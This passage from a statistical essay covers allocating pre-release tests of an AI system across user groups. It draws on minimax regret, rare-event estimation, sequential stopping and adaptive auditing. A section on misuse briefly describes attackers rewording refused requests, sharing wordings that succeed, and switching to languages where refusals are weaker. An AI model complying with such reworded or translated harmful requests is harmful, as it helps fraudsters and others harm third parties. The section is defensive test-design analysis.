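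General results on regret depend on the same kind of limit. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives bounds on maximum regret proportional to the range between the best and worst outcomes. If that range is infinite, no finite sample guarantees a finite bound. Stoye likewise notes that researchers must know bounds on outcomes in advance to rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

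A Bayesian developer has the same difficulty if the expected loss from a failure is infinite, because any positive probability of failure would then outweigh every finite benefit. The developer could instead judge release by a quantile of users' outcomes, such as the median, which can stay finite when the average does not. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, studied this approach for outcomes in a limited range and found that the data may then be irrelevant. When a trial has fixed numbers of treated and untreated people, every treatment rule is equally good by this criterion. When the status quo's quantile is already known, the best rule may be always to treat or never to treat, depending on the value of that quantile. A disaster that affects one person in 10,000 would also have almost no effect on the median.

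The developer therefore needs evidence of an upper limit on *L*, which more tests of the failure rate cannot provide. A restricted version may help if it removes the actions or information that could cause the largest losses. If no restriction makes a limit credible, minimax regret favours withholding the system.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for a failure to appear in ordinary tests. Some of these methods use the fact that a language model can give many different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that produces a safe answer in one test may still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts.

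In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each prompt in a small evaluation. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, then extend it to predict the probabilities for the worst prompts in a larger set. In one set of tests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests of worst prompts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the prompts.

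A tenfold error may not matter if the failure rate is a thousand times below break-even, but it can reverse a decision near break-even. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts are the worst, and they assume that evaluation prompts resemble those in real use. To reduce costs, most experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful text, although a model could express the same information in many other ways.

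Weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, makes failures more common during testing, then weights each failure to correct the estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

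Those savings apply to one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues also reworded harmful questions without trying to trick the models, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for Microsoft's Phi-4. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts, or that one prompt in 10,000 always fails. Weighted sampling of answers helps greatly in the first case, but in the second the developer still has to find the dangerous prompt.

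*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended weighted sampling to much rarer events by training a model to produce them more often. For the appearance of specified tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the errors remained large. For events rarer than one in ten million, GPT-2 estimates based on 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

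The altered model must also produce every important kind of failure reasonably often. If it produces only one kind, the estimate can miss most of the risk. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, which repeatedly edits answers and accepts or rejects each change. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

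In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful answers without altering the model. They pause partly written answers, make more copies of those that seem likely to become harmful, and adjust the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and one that grouped answers at random was less than a fifth as efficient. A developer can, however, reuse the samples after broadening the definition of harm. In one such test, the method's best estimates were within 2% of the reference value, while estimates from two methods designed for the original definition were about 60% too low.

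All these methods need prompts that represent each group's real use and a reliable way to recognize harmful answers. Those that alter a model also need access to its internals.

The best estimator also depends on which errors the developer most wants to avoid. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on models with one, two and four layers. The paper's own method usually did better when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. Some methods that searched for dangerous prompts found none and returned an estimate of zero, even though the true probability was positive. A developer who took that zero as evidence of safety could release a harmful system.

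## Testing in rounds

The formulas so far fix every group's number of tests in advance. A developer can instead run some of the tests and use the results to decide how to allocate the rest. The first results may settle the decision for one group, as in an earlier example, so that its remaining tests can go to other groups. The developer can also use them to correct poor guesses about noise.

### A two-round procedure

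No published paper appears to give such a procedure for groups of AI users, but a simple one follows from the one-round formula and ordinary confidence intervals:

1. Spend about a fifth of the tests, divided by the minimax-regret formula with the best available guesses of the noise.
2. Calculate each group's noise, its average net effect and a 95% confidence interval for that effect.
3. Stop testing any group whose interval lies entirely above or below zero, and release or withhold the system accordingly.
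4. Divide the remaining tests among the other groups so that each group's total over both rounds is proportional to (α_g *s_g*)^(2/3).

The table applies this to the four-group example, with 10,000 tests, a noise of 1 and invented first-round results.

| Group | First-round tests | Average effect (95% interval) | Total after two rounds | One-round allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 1,312 | +0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 1,312 | 6,561 |
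| 14% | 410 | +0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 410 | 2,053 |
| 5% | 207 | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.19) | 6,168 | 1,033 |
| 1% | 71 | −0.10 (−0.33 to 0.13) | 2,110 | 353 |

The first round settles the two largest groups, and the other two share the remaining 8,000 tests. The smallest group gets six times as many tests as it would if all the testing were done in one round, which cuts its maximum regret per member from 0.009 to 0.004. Alternatively, the developer could give the two unsettled groups only as many tests as they would get in one-round testing, and finish after about 3,100 tests instead of 10,000.

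Stopping after the first round is occasionally a mistake, but an interval that excludes zero is rarely on the wrong side of zero unless the true effect is small. In the smallest group, these mistakes add at most about 0.0004 to expected regret.

The procedure suits groups whose failures are fairly common. If a group's break-even failure rate is 2%, a first round of 71 tests with no failures still leaves an upper confidence bound of about 4%, which is too high to justify stopping.

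### Why the worst case gains little

This procedure does little to reduce maximum regret because the worst case lies close to break-even, where a first round rarely settles which side a group is on. In the smallest group, whose worst case is an effect of about ±0.04, the standard error after 71 tests is 0.12, so the interval includes zero about 94% of the time. The same is true of the other groups in their worst cases. About three times in four, the first round would settle none of the four groups, and the second round would complete the one-round allocation.

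Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, proves a stronger result for a trial that compares two treatments. The experimenter can change the share of participants in each treatment as results arrive, but the minimax-regret rule uses Neyman allocation throughout, which sets the shares in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's outcomes. In the worst case, one treatment is better by a fixed amount, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An observation of either treatment is then equally informative, whatever the earlier results were, so changing the shares gains nothing.

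Even in the worst case, an experimenter who can stop at any time reaches the same regret with 40% fewer observations on average than one who fixes the number in advance. The experimenter stops when the difference between the two treatments' averages, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold. In the worst case, this rule picks the wrong treatment 23.5% of the time, but the two treatments then differ little.

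*Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (Kato, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about Neyman allocation when the total is fixed and the experimenter must estimate the noise along the way. For pass/fail outcomes, the allocation reduces to an even split. However, the proof seems to contain an error, because it states that no rule can have a maximum regret below about 0.61 × (σ₁ + σ₂)/√*T*, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and *T* is the number of observations. By the same calculation as for a single group, Neyman allocation achieves 0.17 × (σ₁ + σ₂)/√*T* for normal outcomes with known noise. Adusumilli's result does not depend on Kato's.

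Both theorems concern two treatments in one population. With several groups, however, stopping early in one frees tests for another. Reallocating those tests can reduce regret somewhat even in the worst case, if the developer checks results often enough to stop early.

### A stopping rule for each group

Adusumilli's stopping rule carries over to a single group whose tests the developer compares with a fixed break-even point. Let *c* be the cost of one test divided by the number of people in the group, in units of welfare. The developer adds up the net effects of the group's tests and stops when the sum, positive or negative, reaches about

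0.43 × *s_g*^(4/3)/*c*^(1/3).

If *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, a good conversation adds 1 to the sum and a failed one subtracts 1. The developer then stops when the numbers of good and failed conversations differ by a set margin. The next table uses the earlier prices for the four-group example, $5 per test and $20 per unit of welfare, with a million users.

| Group | Margin needed to stop | Best fixed number of tests | Average tests, effect 0 | Effect ±0.1 | Effect ±0.3 |
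|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 63 | 4,198 | 3,969 | 630 | 210 |
| 14% | 35 | 1,313 | 1,225 | 349 | 117 |
| 5% | 25 | 661 | 625 | 247 | 83 |
| 1% | 15 | 226 | 225 | 136 | 50 |
| Total | | 6,398 | 6,044 | 1,362 | 460 |

An effect of 0.3 means a failure rate of 35% when the break-even rate is 50%. If every group's effect were that large, the developer would need 7% of the tests that a fixed plan requires. The maximum regret is also lower in every group than under the fixed plan.

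Under this rule, testing lasts longest when the effect is zero, which is when the decision matters least. Adusumilli attributes this to the worst case behind the rule, in which the effect must be one of two values on either side of zero. A long run of balanced results is then just bad luck, and the experimenter should carry on as if starting again. A Bayesian with a normal prior would instead conclude that the effect is probably close to zero and stop. A developer could reasonably combine the two approaches by capping the number of tests for each group.

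Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, works similarly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which applies sequential testing to robots, notes that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when choosing between two exactly specified hypotheses.

A developer can check results in batches instead of after every test. Adusumilli shows that this makes almost no difference if each batch is a small part of the total. But the ordinary 95% interval in the two-round procedure is suitable for only one or two checks. With repeated checks, the interval for a group exactly at break-even will eventually exclude zero, so the developer needs a wider interval or a rule designed for continuous monitoring.

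### How far to trust a small first round

A small first round can give badly wrong estimates of the noise. If a group breaks even at a 2% failure rate, a system that fails at exactly that rate would pass all 71 first-round tests about 24% of the time. The estimated noise would then be zero, and the formula would give the group no more tests.

*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies this problem in trials that use a pilot to decide how many participants each treatment gets in the main experiment. Yamin simulated pilots with data from four published field experiments and compared three allocation rules. The first uses a default allocation regardless of the pilot results. The second, feasible Neyman allocation, uses the pilot's noise estimates as if they were exact. The third, conditional minimax regret, calculates a confidence interval for each noise level and chooses the allocation with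 the smallest maximum regret over those intervals.

The closest case to testing several groups is an experiment on reference letters for South African job seekers, with men and women sampled separately. The table shows how much each rule raised the variance of the estimated average effect above the lowest possible value.

| Pilot size | Ignore the pilot | Treat estimates as exact | Conditional minimax regret |
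|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.6% | 72.1% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| 250 | 5.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

Treating the pilot's estimates as exact was worse than ignoring the pilot unless it had more than 250 participants. With only two treatments and no subgroups, there was even less to gain, because the default allocation was never more than 0.84% above the minimum.

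For two treatments, the cautious rule applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the two intervals. If one standard deviation is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.1 and 0.3, the midpoints are 0.3 and 0.2, so the first treatment gets 60% of the participants. When the intervals are too wide to be informative, the rule returns the default allocation.

Yamin recommends a pilot of roughly *n*^(2/3) out of *n* observations, or about 460 out of 10,000. The first round suggested above is larger because it must also settle some release decisions. Yamin considers only precision, but a pilot that adds little precision could still save many tests by showing that some groups need no more testing. For pass/fail tests whose failures are all equally severe, the developer can avoid the problem by calculating the noise from *B* and *L* at break-even, as before. A first round is then useful mainly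 for measuring how much failures vary in severity.

### Designing the second round around the decision

The second round can bring larger gains if it focuses on what the developer still needs to decide. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2026) illustrates this with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. In the example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between boys and girls in primary and secondary school, aiming for as many as possible to finish secondary school.

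Higbee simulated a first wave of data from the original experiment, followed by a second wave of the same size. The second wave either repeated the original design or had new subsidy amounts and new chances of treatment for boys and girls, chosen using the first wave's results. With 500 or 1,000 children in each wave, the redesign reduced the expected regret of the final policy by 50 to 70%. The gain was smaller with 250 per wave, but the redesign still reduced expected regret more than doubling the sample under the original design would have.

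These figures probably overstate what a developer could gain by moving tests between groups. Higbee's experimenter could change the treatment itself, and the best designs gave large subsidies to a few secondary-school students. The regret is also an average, not a maximum, over plausible states near points where the best policy is hard to identify. Higbee's theorems do not cover yes-or-no treatment choices with linear welfare, and the release decision here has that form. The example still supports using later tests for decisions that remain open, even if that leaves some other estimates imprecise.

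### Searching for a group nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of groups, but a system may fail a group the developer didn't think to list. There are also usually too many possible groups to test them all.

*An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) searches for the worst group with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the groups measured so far and uses it to choose which group to measure next. For systems that predicted people's incomes from census data, this method found the worst combination of age, race, gender and family relationship after measuring about 100 groups, much sooner than random or exhaustive search. But each measurement required labelled data from that group, and the method does not guarantee that the apparent worst group is really failing.

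Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, add such a guarantee. They define a failure mode as any group that makes up at least a chosen share of cases (5% in their experiments) and has an average score below a chosen threshold. The null hypothesis is that no such group exists.

The automated auditor converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After every graded answer, it retrains a set of small neural networks to predict the system's score on the remaining questions. If the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores fall below the threshold, it draws the next question from them. Otherwise, it draws from the half of the questions with the lowest confidence bounds, which includes questions that seem hard and questions whose scores it predicts with little certainty.

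The statistical test works like a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 83% correct and the auditor bets that the system is right only 60% of the time on the questions the auditor selects. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.17 = 2.35, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83 = 0.72. Under the null hypothesis that every large enough group meets the threshold, the stake cannot grow on average, however the auditor picks the questions, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every answer, stop at any time, and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the stake reaches 20. If the system is right only 60% of the time on the selected questions, rejection takes roughly 20 questions.

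The version that worked best in the experiments adjusts each bet to the latest predictions. It also spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, because the auditor needs time to find a weak group.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts information such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor did not know the categories, yet it sampled most often from those where the model was least accurate.

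Rare, severe failures take longer to detect. If break-even is a 2% failure rate and the system fails in 4% of a group's conversations, a bet on 4% needs about 380 tests of that group on average to reach 20, even if the auditor knows from the start which group to test.

### Why a clean audit is not proof of safety

An auditor that finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places. To describe what a clean audit shows, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will have settled on a failing group by the time it has run a set number of tests. A system passes when the evidence is strong enough to reject this hypothesis. They prove that no valid statistical test can reliably reject it before the auditor has run that many tests.

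A pass therefore means only that testing with this strategy did not find a failing group. When researchers deliberately made a system worse at chemistry questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed it. A pass would rule out failure modes only if the budget were unlimited and the strategy were certain to eventually find any that exist.

Even a perfect auditor would miss groups below the minimum size. With a minimum of 5%, the search could miss people in acute distress, who make up 1% of users in the running example. A lower minimum would include them but make the search harder. The auditor also needs questions from a group to find it, so a language missing from the test set stays untested. A single threshold does not suit groups with different break-even rates. A developer could instead score each conversation by its net effect and search for groups whose average is below zero.

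### Correcting the bias from adaptive testing

When a developer tests many groups, the highest measured failure rate is usually above that group's true rate. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in each of 20 groups and the developer tests it 50 times in each group. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 18.5% on average, purely by chance. A developer who withheld the system from a group because of such a figure might be reacting to noise.

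Testing a group further only when it looks bad biases its estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a group's true net effect is zero, its noise is 1 and the developer starts with 100 tests. If their average is positive, the developer stops. If it is negative, the developer runs 100 more and averages all 200. Because the extra tests dilute only unlucky first results, the expected final average is +0.02 instead of zero. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, that understates the failure rate by one percentage point.

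The simplest correction is to use the first round only to choose which groups to test further, then estimate their failure rates from new tests alone. This removes both biases but discards some data. New tests are also necessary after an adaptive audit, because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the system fails in a group as a whole. If an audit suggested that a system was failing a group that made up 5% of users, previously counted as part of the largest group in the four-group example, the developer could add it to the list. With equal noise, the formula would give it about 960 of 10,000 new tests, drawn at random from that group's use.

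Another correction keeps all the data but requires the developer to choose each test's group at random, with known probabilities. Kato uses a version called augmented inverse probability weighting. At each step, the developer starts from the current estimate of a group's average. If the next test comes from that group, the developer adds the difference between the result and the estimate, divided by the probability of having chosen the group. For a group with a 10% chance of selection, the difference is therefore multiplied by ten. The average of these values over all steps is unbiased, but only if every group always has some chance of selection, so a developer cannot use this method for a group it has stopped testing. Kato also notes that the ordinary average, though biased, performs better in small samples.

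The release decision may not require bias-corrected estimates. Adusumilli's rule chooses the treatment with the higher uncorrected average, and his calculation of maximum regret already includes the effects of stopping early. A developer can likewise simulate the whole multi-round procedure, including its biases, and check its maximum regret. Corrected estimates matter more when the developer publishes failure rates or compares them between groups.

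## Where release of an AI system differs from a clinical trial

The allocation formulas come from work on randomized trials, so they suit AI release only where the two situations are alike. The models of Manski and Tetenov and Hu and colleagues rest on five assumptions, some of them unstated:

- The treatments stay the same during and after the trial.
- One person's treatment does not affect anyone else.
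- Nobody changes their behaviour to make the treatment do harm.
- Participants come from the population that will later get the treatment, and its response does not change.
- Participants' own risks and benefits do not count, only the information they provide.

AI release can break all five. Some of the failures call for more tests of small groups and others for fewer.

### Tests that find faults to repair

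Researchers who learn that a drug harms older patients can advise against giving it to them but cannot repair the drug, whereas a developer who learns that an AI system gives older users dangerous advice can change the system before releasing it. A test of an AI system can therefore be useful even if it would never change the release decision.

A simple model shows how this affects the allocation. It is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose each group may have one undetected fault, which affects a share *p* of the group's conversations and costs *L_g* each time. If any of the group's *n_g* tests triggers the fault, the developer repairs it. Otherwise, the fault remains after release. Its expected cost, averaged over all users, is

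α_g *L_g* × *p*(1 − *p*)^*n_g*.

A more common fault does more harm if released, but testing is also more likely to catch it. The expected loss is therefore largest for a fault that affects about one conversation in *n_g*, and this worst-case loss is about α_g *L_g*/(*e* *n_g*), where *e* is about 2.72. Minimizing the sum of these losses across groups makes *n_g* proportional to √(α_g *L_g*).

In the four-group example, with 10,000 tests and equally costly failures, the groups get 5,618, 2,350, 1,404 and 628 tests, whereas the smallest group got 353 under the minimax-regret formula. Severity also matters more, since raising *L* from 10 to 100 gives a group 3.2 times as many tests before rescaling, compared with 2.2 times under the minimax-regret formula. In the earlier example with office workers and people in acute distress, those in distress would get 479 of the 1,220 tests instead of 235.

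If the system has only one fault and the developer does not know which group it affects, the developer minimizes the largest of the four losses instead of their sum. This makes *n_g* proportional to α_g *L_g*, which is proportional allocation when failures are equally costly across groups. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos found the same rule for software testing in 1993. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) explains that they looked for the allocation that gives the lowest upper confidence bound on the cost of failures when every test passes. They found that each part of a program should be tested in proportion to the cost of its failures multiplied by how often people use it.

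The next table compares four ways to divide the 10,000 tests. Each entry shows how much higher the maximum loss is than under the best allocation for that purpose.

| Allocation | Separate release decisions | A possible fault in every group | One fault in an unknown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| Square root of group size | 2% | 0% | 42% |
| Proportional | 6% | 58% | 0% |
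| Equal | 33% | 58% | 220% |

A developer who uses the minimax-regret allocation for everything does fairly well, at least when failures are equally costly.

Unfamiliar groups should also get more tests because they may have more faults left to find. The developer has probably already repaired many of the faults that affect familiar users. If group *g* could have up to *m_g* separate faults, the number of tests it gets should be proportional to √(*m_g* α_g *L_g*). If a new group could have four times as many faults as a familiar one of the same size, it should get twice as many tests.

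### What software testers learned about dividing tests

Software engineers have argued about this problem since the late 1970s. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and runs some tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs from the whole range. Simulations by Duran and Ntafos in 1984 showed only a slight advantage for partition testing, which most people had expected to find many more faults. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and got similar results. They concluded that partition testing works best when the tester builds narrow classes around failures that are likely to occur.

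T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu later proved that if each class gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. They also proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. Suppose 1% of all inputs cause failures, one class contains 90% of the inputs, and a second class contains the other 10%. The table shows the chance that 100 tests find at least one failure.

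| Division of tests | All failures in the larger class | All failures in the smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63% | 63% |
| Proportional (90 and 10) | 63% | 65% |
| Equal (50 and 50) | 43% | 99.5% |

Proportional allocation is never worse than random testing here, but its advantage is small. The equal split does much worse in one case and much better in the other. Chen and colleagues describe proportional allocation as conservative and say they never called it the best way to do partition testing. Researchers still use it, and *PSALM* (2025) applies it to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program gives consistent outputs for related inputs when nobody knows the right output.

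Chen and Yu (1997) also used the maximin criterion, looking for the allocation with the best worst-case performance. Their algorithm gives every class one test, then gives each further test to the class with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs, so the allocation is as close to proportional as whole numbers allow. Under maximin, there was no reason to test before a release decision, because never releasing was a safe option. A tester looking for faults has no such option, because running no tests finds no faults.

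In *A decision-theoretic approach to the test allocation problem in partition testing*, Chen and Yu (2002) treated dividing tests as a standard problem of decision-making under uncertainty. They developed algorithms for several well-known criteria and compared them in a simulation. Textbook lists of such criteria usually include minimax regret, so software researchers may have used it to allocate tests more than twenty years ago.

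These results assume that the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. A tester who can rank the classes by failure rate can do better. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, prove that moving tests from classes with lower failure rates to classes with higher ones never reduces the chance of finding at least one failure. They suggest ranking the classes by the complexity of the code or by past failures. They advise against following the rule to its limit, which would put every test in the class with the highest failure rate, because a program usually has several faults and the tester wants to find them all.

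Covering every class is more valuable when failure rates are uncertain. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treats the failure rates as random and independent, with the same expected value. Under these assumptions, partition testing with *k* classes can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a fault. Suppose one of four classes contains nearly all the inputs, and each class has a 5% chance of failing every test and otherwise passes them all. Four random tests would almost always come from the largest class, so they would find a failure about 5% of the time. One test from each class would find a failure 18.5% of the time.

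This comparison gives a fault in a tiny class the same weight as a fault in a huge one. In the example, nearly all the harm would come from the largest class, so a developer who weighted faults by the number of people affected would gain little from covering the others. The result is more relevant to AI testing if failures in small groups are much more harmful.

The best allocation also depends on the total number of tests. According to Chen and colleagues, Li and Malaiya found in 1994 that a tester with few tests should favour heavily used parts of a program even more than their use would suggest, while a tester with many should spread them more evenly. The Bayesian formulas for release decisions follow the same pattern.

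### Keeping two sets of tests

A developer cannot use the same tests to find faults and to decide on release. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between tests meant to find failures, which should use strange inputs, and tests meant to build confidence, which should resemble everyday use. They also point out that passing a set of tests means little once a programmer has corrected the faults those tests found. Suppose a chatbot fails 5 of 100 test conversations for a group, and the developer trains it on those five until it passes all 100. The training may have fixed only those five, so the perfect score is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot will fail in new conversations.

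The developer therefore needs fresh tests after the last repair. These should cover every group, because extra training that fixes a language model's answers for one group can change its answers for others.

In the four-group example with *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, the sum of the two worst-case losses is smallest when the developer spends about 2,900 of the 10,000 tests on finding faults and 7,100 on the release decisions. The release decisions get more tests because doubling the tests reduces the regret from wrong decisions by only 29%, while it halves the loss from undetected faults. This calculation assumes that the developer can repair every fault the tests reveal and that no repair creates a new one. If repairs often fail, more tests should go to the release decisions.

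### Harm to people who are not users

For most drugs, it is reasonable to start by assuming that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, although there are exceptions, such as vaccines, where a vaccinated person may infect fewer others. Many AI systems, by contrast, are built to make or inform decisions about people who never use them.

*A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Anna Lenhart, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives examples of systems that help decide who gets a housing voucher, a job or bail, and calls the people affected "decision subjects". For such systems, it is wrong to weight groups by their share of users.

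Suppose recruiters make up 0.1% of a system's users, but each of their conversations ranks 200 job applicants. If a fault harms all 200 in the same way, both the net effect and the noise of a conversation are 200 times as large as for a single applicant. The minimax-regret formula then gives recruiters 34 times as many tests before rescaling. If mistakes about different applicants are independent, the noise is only 14 times as large and recruiters get about six times as many tests, because each test provides 200 separate results. The developer should also divide the tests by the applicants' characteristics, such as age or race, because the recruiters' own matter much less.

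Fraud is a more extreme case. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's users ask for help with fraud, and each time it complies, the victims lose 500. Everyone else gains 0.5 per conversation on average, with noise 1. The developer cannot recognize the fraudsters in advance, so it has to make a joint decision. Release breaks even if the chatbot complies with about 20% of the fraud requests. At that rate, the noise of a test with a fraud request is 500 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 200. Since the best allocation for a joint decision is proportional to α_g s_g, the developer should use about half of all tests on these users. Allocation in proportion to group size would give them 50 tests out of 10,000.

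A developer who considered only users' welfare would wrongly count an effective phishing email as a success, because it gives the user what they asked for.

### People who search for weaknesses

The formulas treat each group's failure rate as a fixed number that the tests estimate. But people who want to misuse an AI system try to make it fail, whereas patients do not try to make a drug fail, though bacteria can evolve resistance to it. If the system refuses a request, these people can reword it and try again. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. If someone then publishes a wording that works nine times out of ten, the failure rate for such requests can rise from 1% to 90% without any change to the system.

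Hu and colleagues also define the worst case using an imaginary adversary who knows the sample sizes and the decision rule and chooses the effects that cause the most regret. This adversary sets the effects close to break-even and cannot change them afterwards. A real attacker wants to cause harm or profit from it, has no reason to stay near break-even, and keeps adjusting after release.

Attackers can also make far more attempts than the developer can. Suppose one in 100,000 varied attempts would reveal a weakness. A developer who runs 10,000 such tests has less than a 10% chance of finding it, while attackers who make a million attempts between them will almost certainly find it. Running more tests of the same kind would raise the developer's chance only slowly. The developer would do better to hire people who are good at finding weaknesses, or to use automated searches that build on partial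 successes.

A language's current share of use is a poor guide to how much misuse testing it needs. If a system refuses dangerous requests less reliably in one language, attackers can switch to that language using translation software. An undetected weakness therefore does about as much harm in a rarely used language as in a common one. The developer should divide misuse tests equally among the languages, by the same reasoning as for a single fault in an unknown group. If the four groups in the running example were language groups, the smallest would get a quarter of the misuse tests, compared with 3.5% under the minimax-regret formula.

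Chen and colleagues report that Voas, Charron and Miller reached a similar conclusion about ordinary programs in 1996. The three argued that testers should check how a program handles inputs that are very unlikely in normal use, because unusual events will occur eventually. Attackers make such events much more likely.

No sample of past attacks can show how well a future attack will work. The largest possible gap between measured and true effects (*k*) may therefore be large for misuse, and test results cannot justify release without a credible limit on *k*. Other evidence, such as proof that the system lacks the knowledge to help with a certain crime, could provide that limit.

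### Results that expire

A drug's chemistry stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. According to Chen and colleagues, testers of new software often do not know how people will use it, and use can change considerably after release. A sample of earlier users also cannot include people who start using a system because of its release.

Manski and Tetenov consider a trial that cannot sample part of the target population. For two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, their bound requires 74 participants per treatment to keep maximum regret at 0.05. If the trial cannot reach 2% of the population, and those people might respond in any way, the requirement rises to 197. If it cannot reach 5%, no sample is large enough for the bound to guarantee 0.05. The bound is cautious, since 0.05 remains achievable until 10% of the population is missing, according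 to Stoye's exact result. But new users could easily make up more than 10% of a growing system's users.

Gradual change has a similar effect. Suppose a group's noise is 1 and its net effect could move by up to 0.01 per month in either direction. Six months after the tests, the true effect could differ from the measured one by 0.06. By the earlier formula for measurement error, maximum regret in the sixth month cannot fall below 0.03, and about 436 tests are enough to reach that level. The largest group in the four-group example gets 6,561 tests, most of which would not improve a decision that has to last six months. If use changes fastest in one group, the developer should run fewer tests of that group before release and repeat them more often afterwards.

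Testing before release and monitoring after it draw on the same graders and budget. If simulated tests and real conversations were equally informative, testing first would be better because the results would protect users from the start. But real conversations avoid the errors of simulated ones. Suppose simulated tests could misstate the smallest group's net effect by 0.05, so that maximum regret cannot fall below 0.025. If the developer released the system after those tests and then accurately graded 353 real conversations during the first month, maximum regret would fall to 0.009 for the rest of the year and average about 0.010 over the full year.

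Monitoring can reveal that the developer was wrong to release the system to a group. But a group that cannot use the system produces no conversations to monitor, so nothing will reveal that the developer was wrong to withhold it. The developer therefore needs better evidence before release about groups that might not get the system. It could also release the system to a small share of such a group, if a failure would not be too harmful.

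Monitoring also means that the developer should shift some fault-finding tests before release toward smaller groups. Large groups trigger their own faults sooner, so the developer is likely to hear about those faults early. Suppose the four groups have ten million conversations between them over the period, and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report and a repair. If failures are equally harmful, the best division of 10,000 fault-finding tests is about 4,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900, compared with 5,618, 2,350, 1,404 and 628 without monitoring. The smallest group should get even more tests if its members are less likely than others to report problems, as may be true of people in acute distress.

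Drug regulators also monitor side effects after approval, so this difference is one of degree. But a regulator who learns of a new side effect can usually still rely on the original trial for the drug's other effects, whereas a developer who replaces an AI system's underlying model may have to repeat most of the tests.

### What participants risk and gain

People who join a trial may benefit from a new treatment or be harmed by it. Manski and Tetenov describe how this puts both a lower and an upper limit on the size of trials. Some critics consider very small trials unethical because they expose people to risk without producing useful evidence. Others object to very large trials because they involve more people than necessary.

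Hu and colleagues leave the risks and benefits of taking part in a trial out of their model and suggest adding them in future work. They ask how to enrol a minority group fairly if its members could both gain more and lose more than other participants, but they do not answer the question. In such a trial, the allocation that leads to the best decisions for the population may place an unfair burden on the participants.

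Scripted tests avoid that problem. If the system in the four-group example has a million users, the smallest group has 10,000 members. A trial that gave every group 2,500 places would have to enrol a quarter of that group. A developer can run 2,500 scripted conversations without involving any of its members, so the ethical limits on oversampling a small group mostly disappear. Some limits remain when real people take part, because graders may have to read disturbing conversations and testing with people in distress could make their condition worse.

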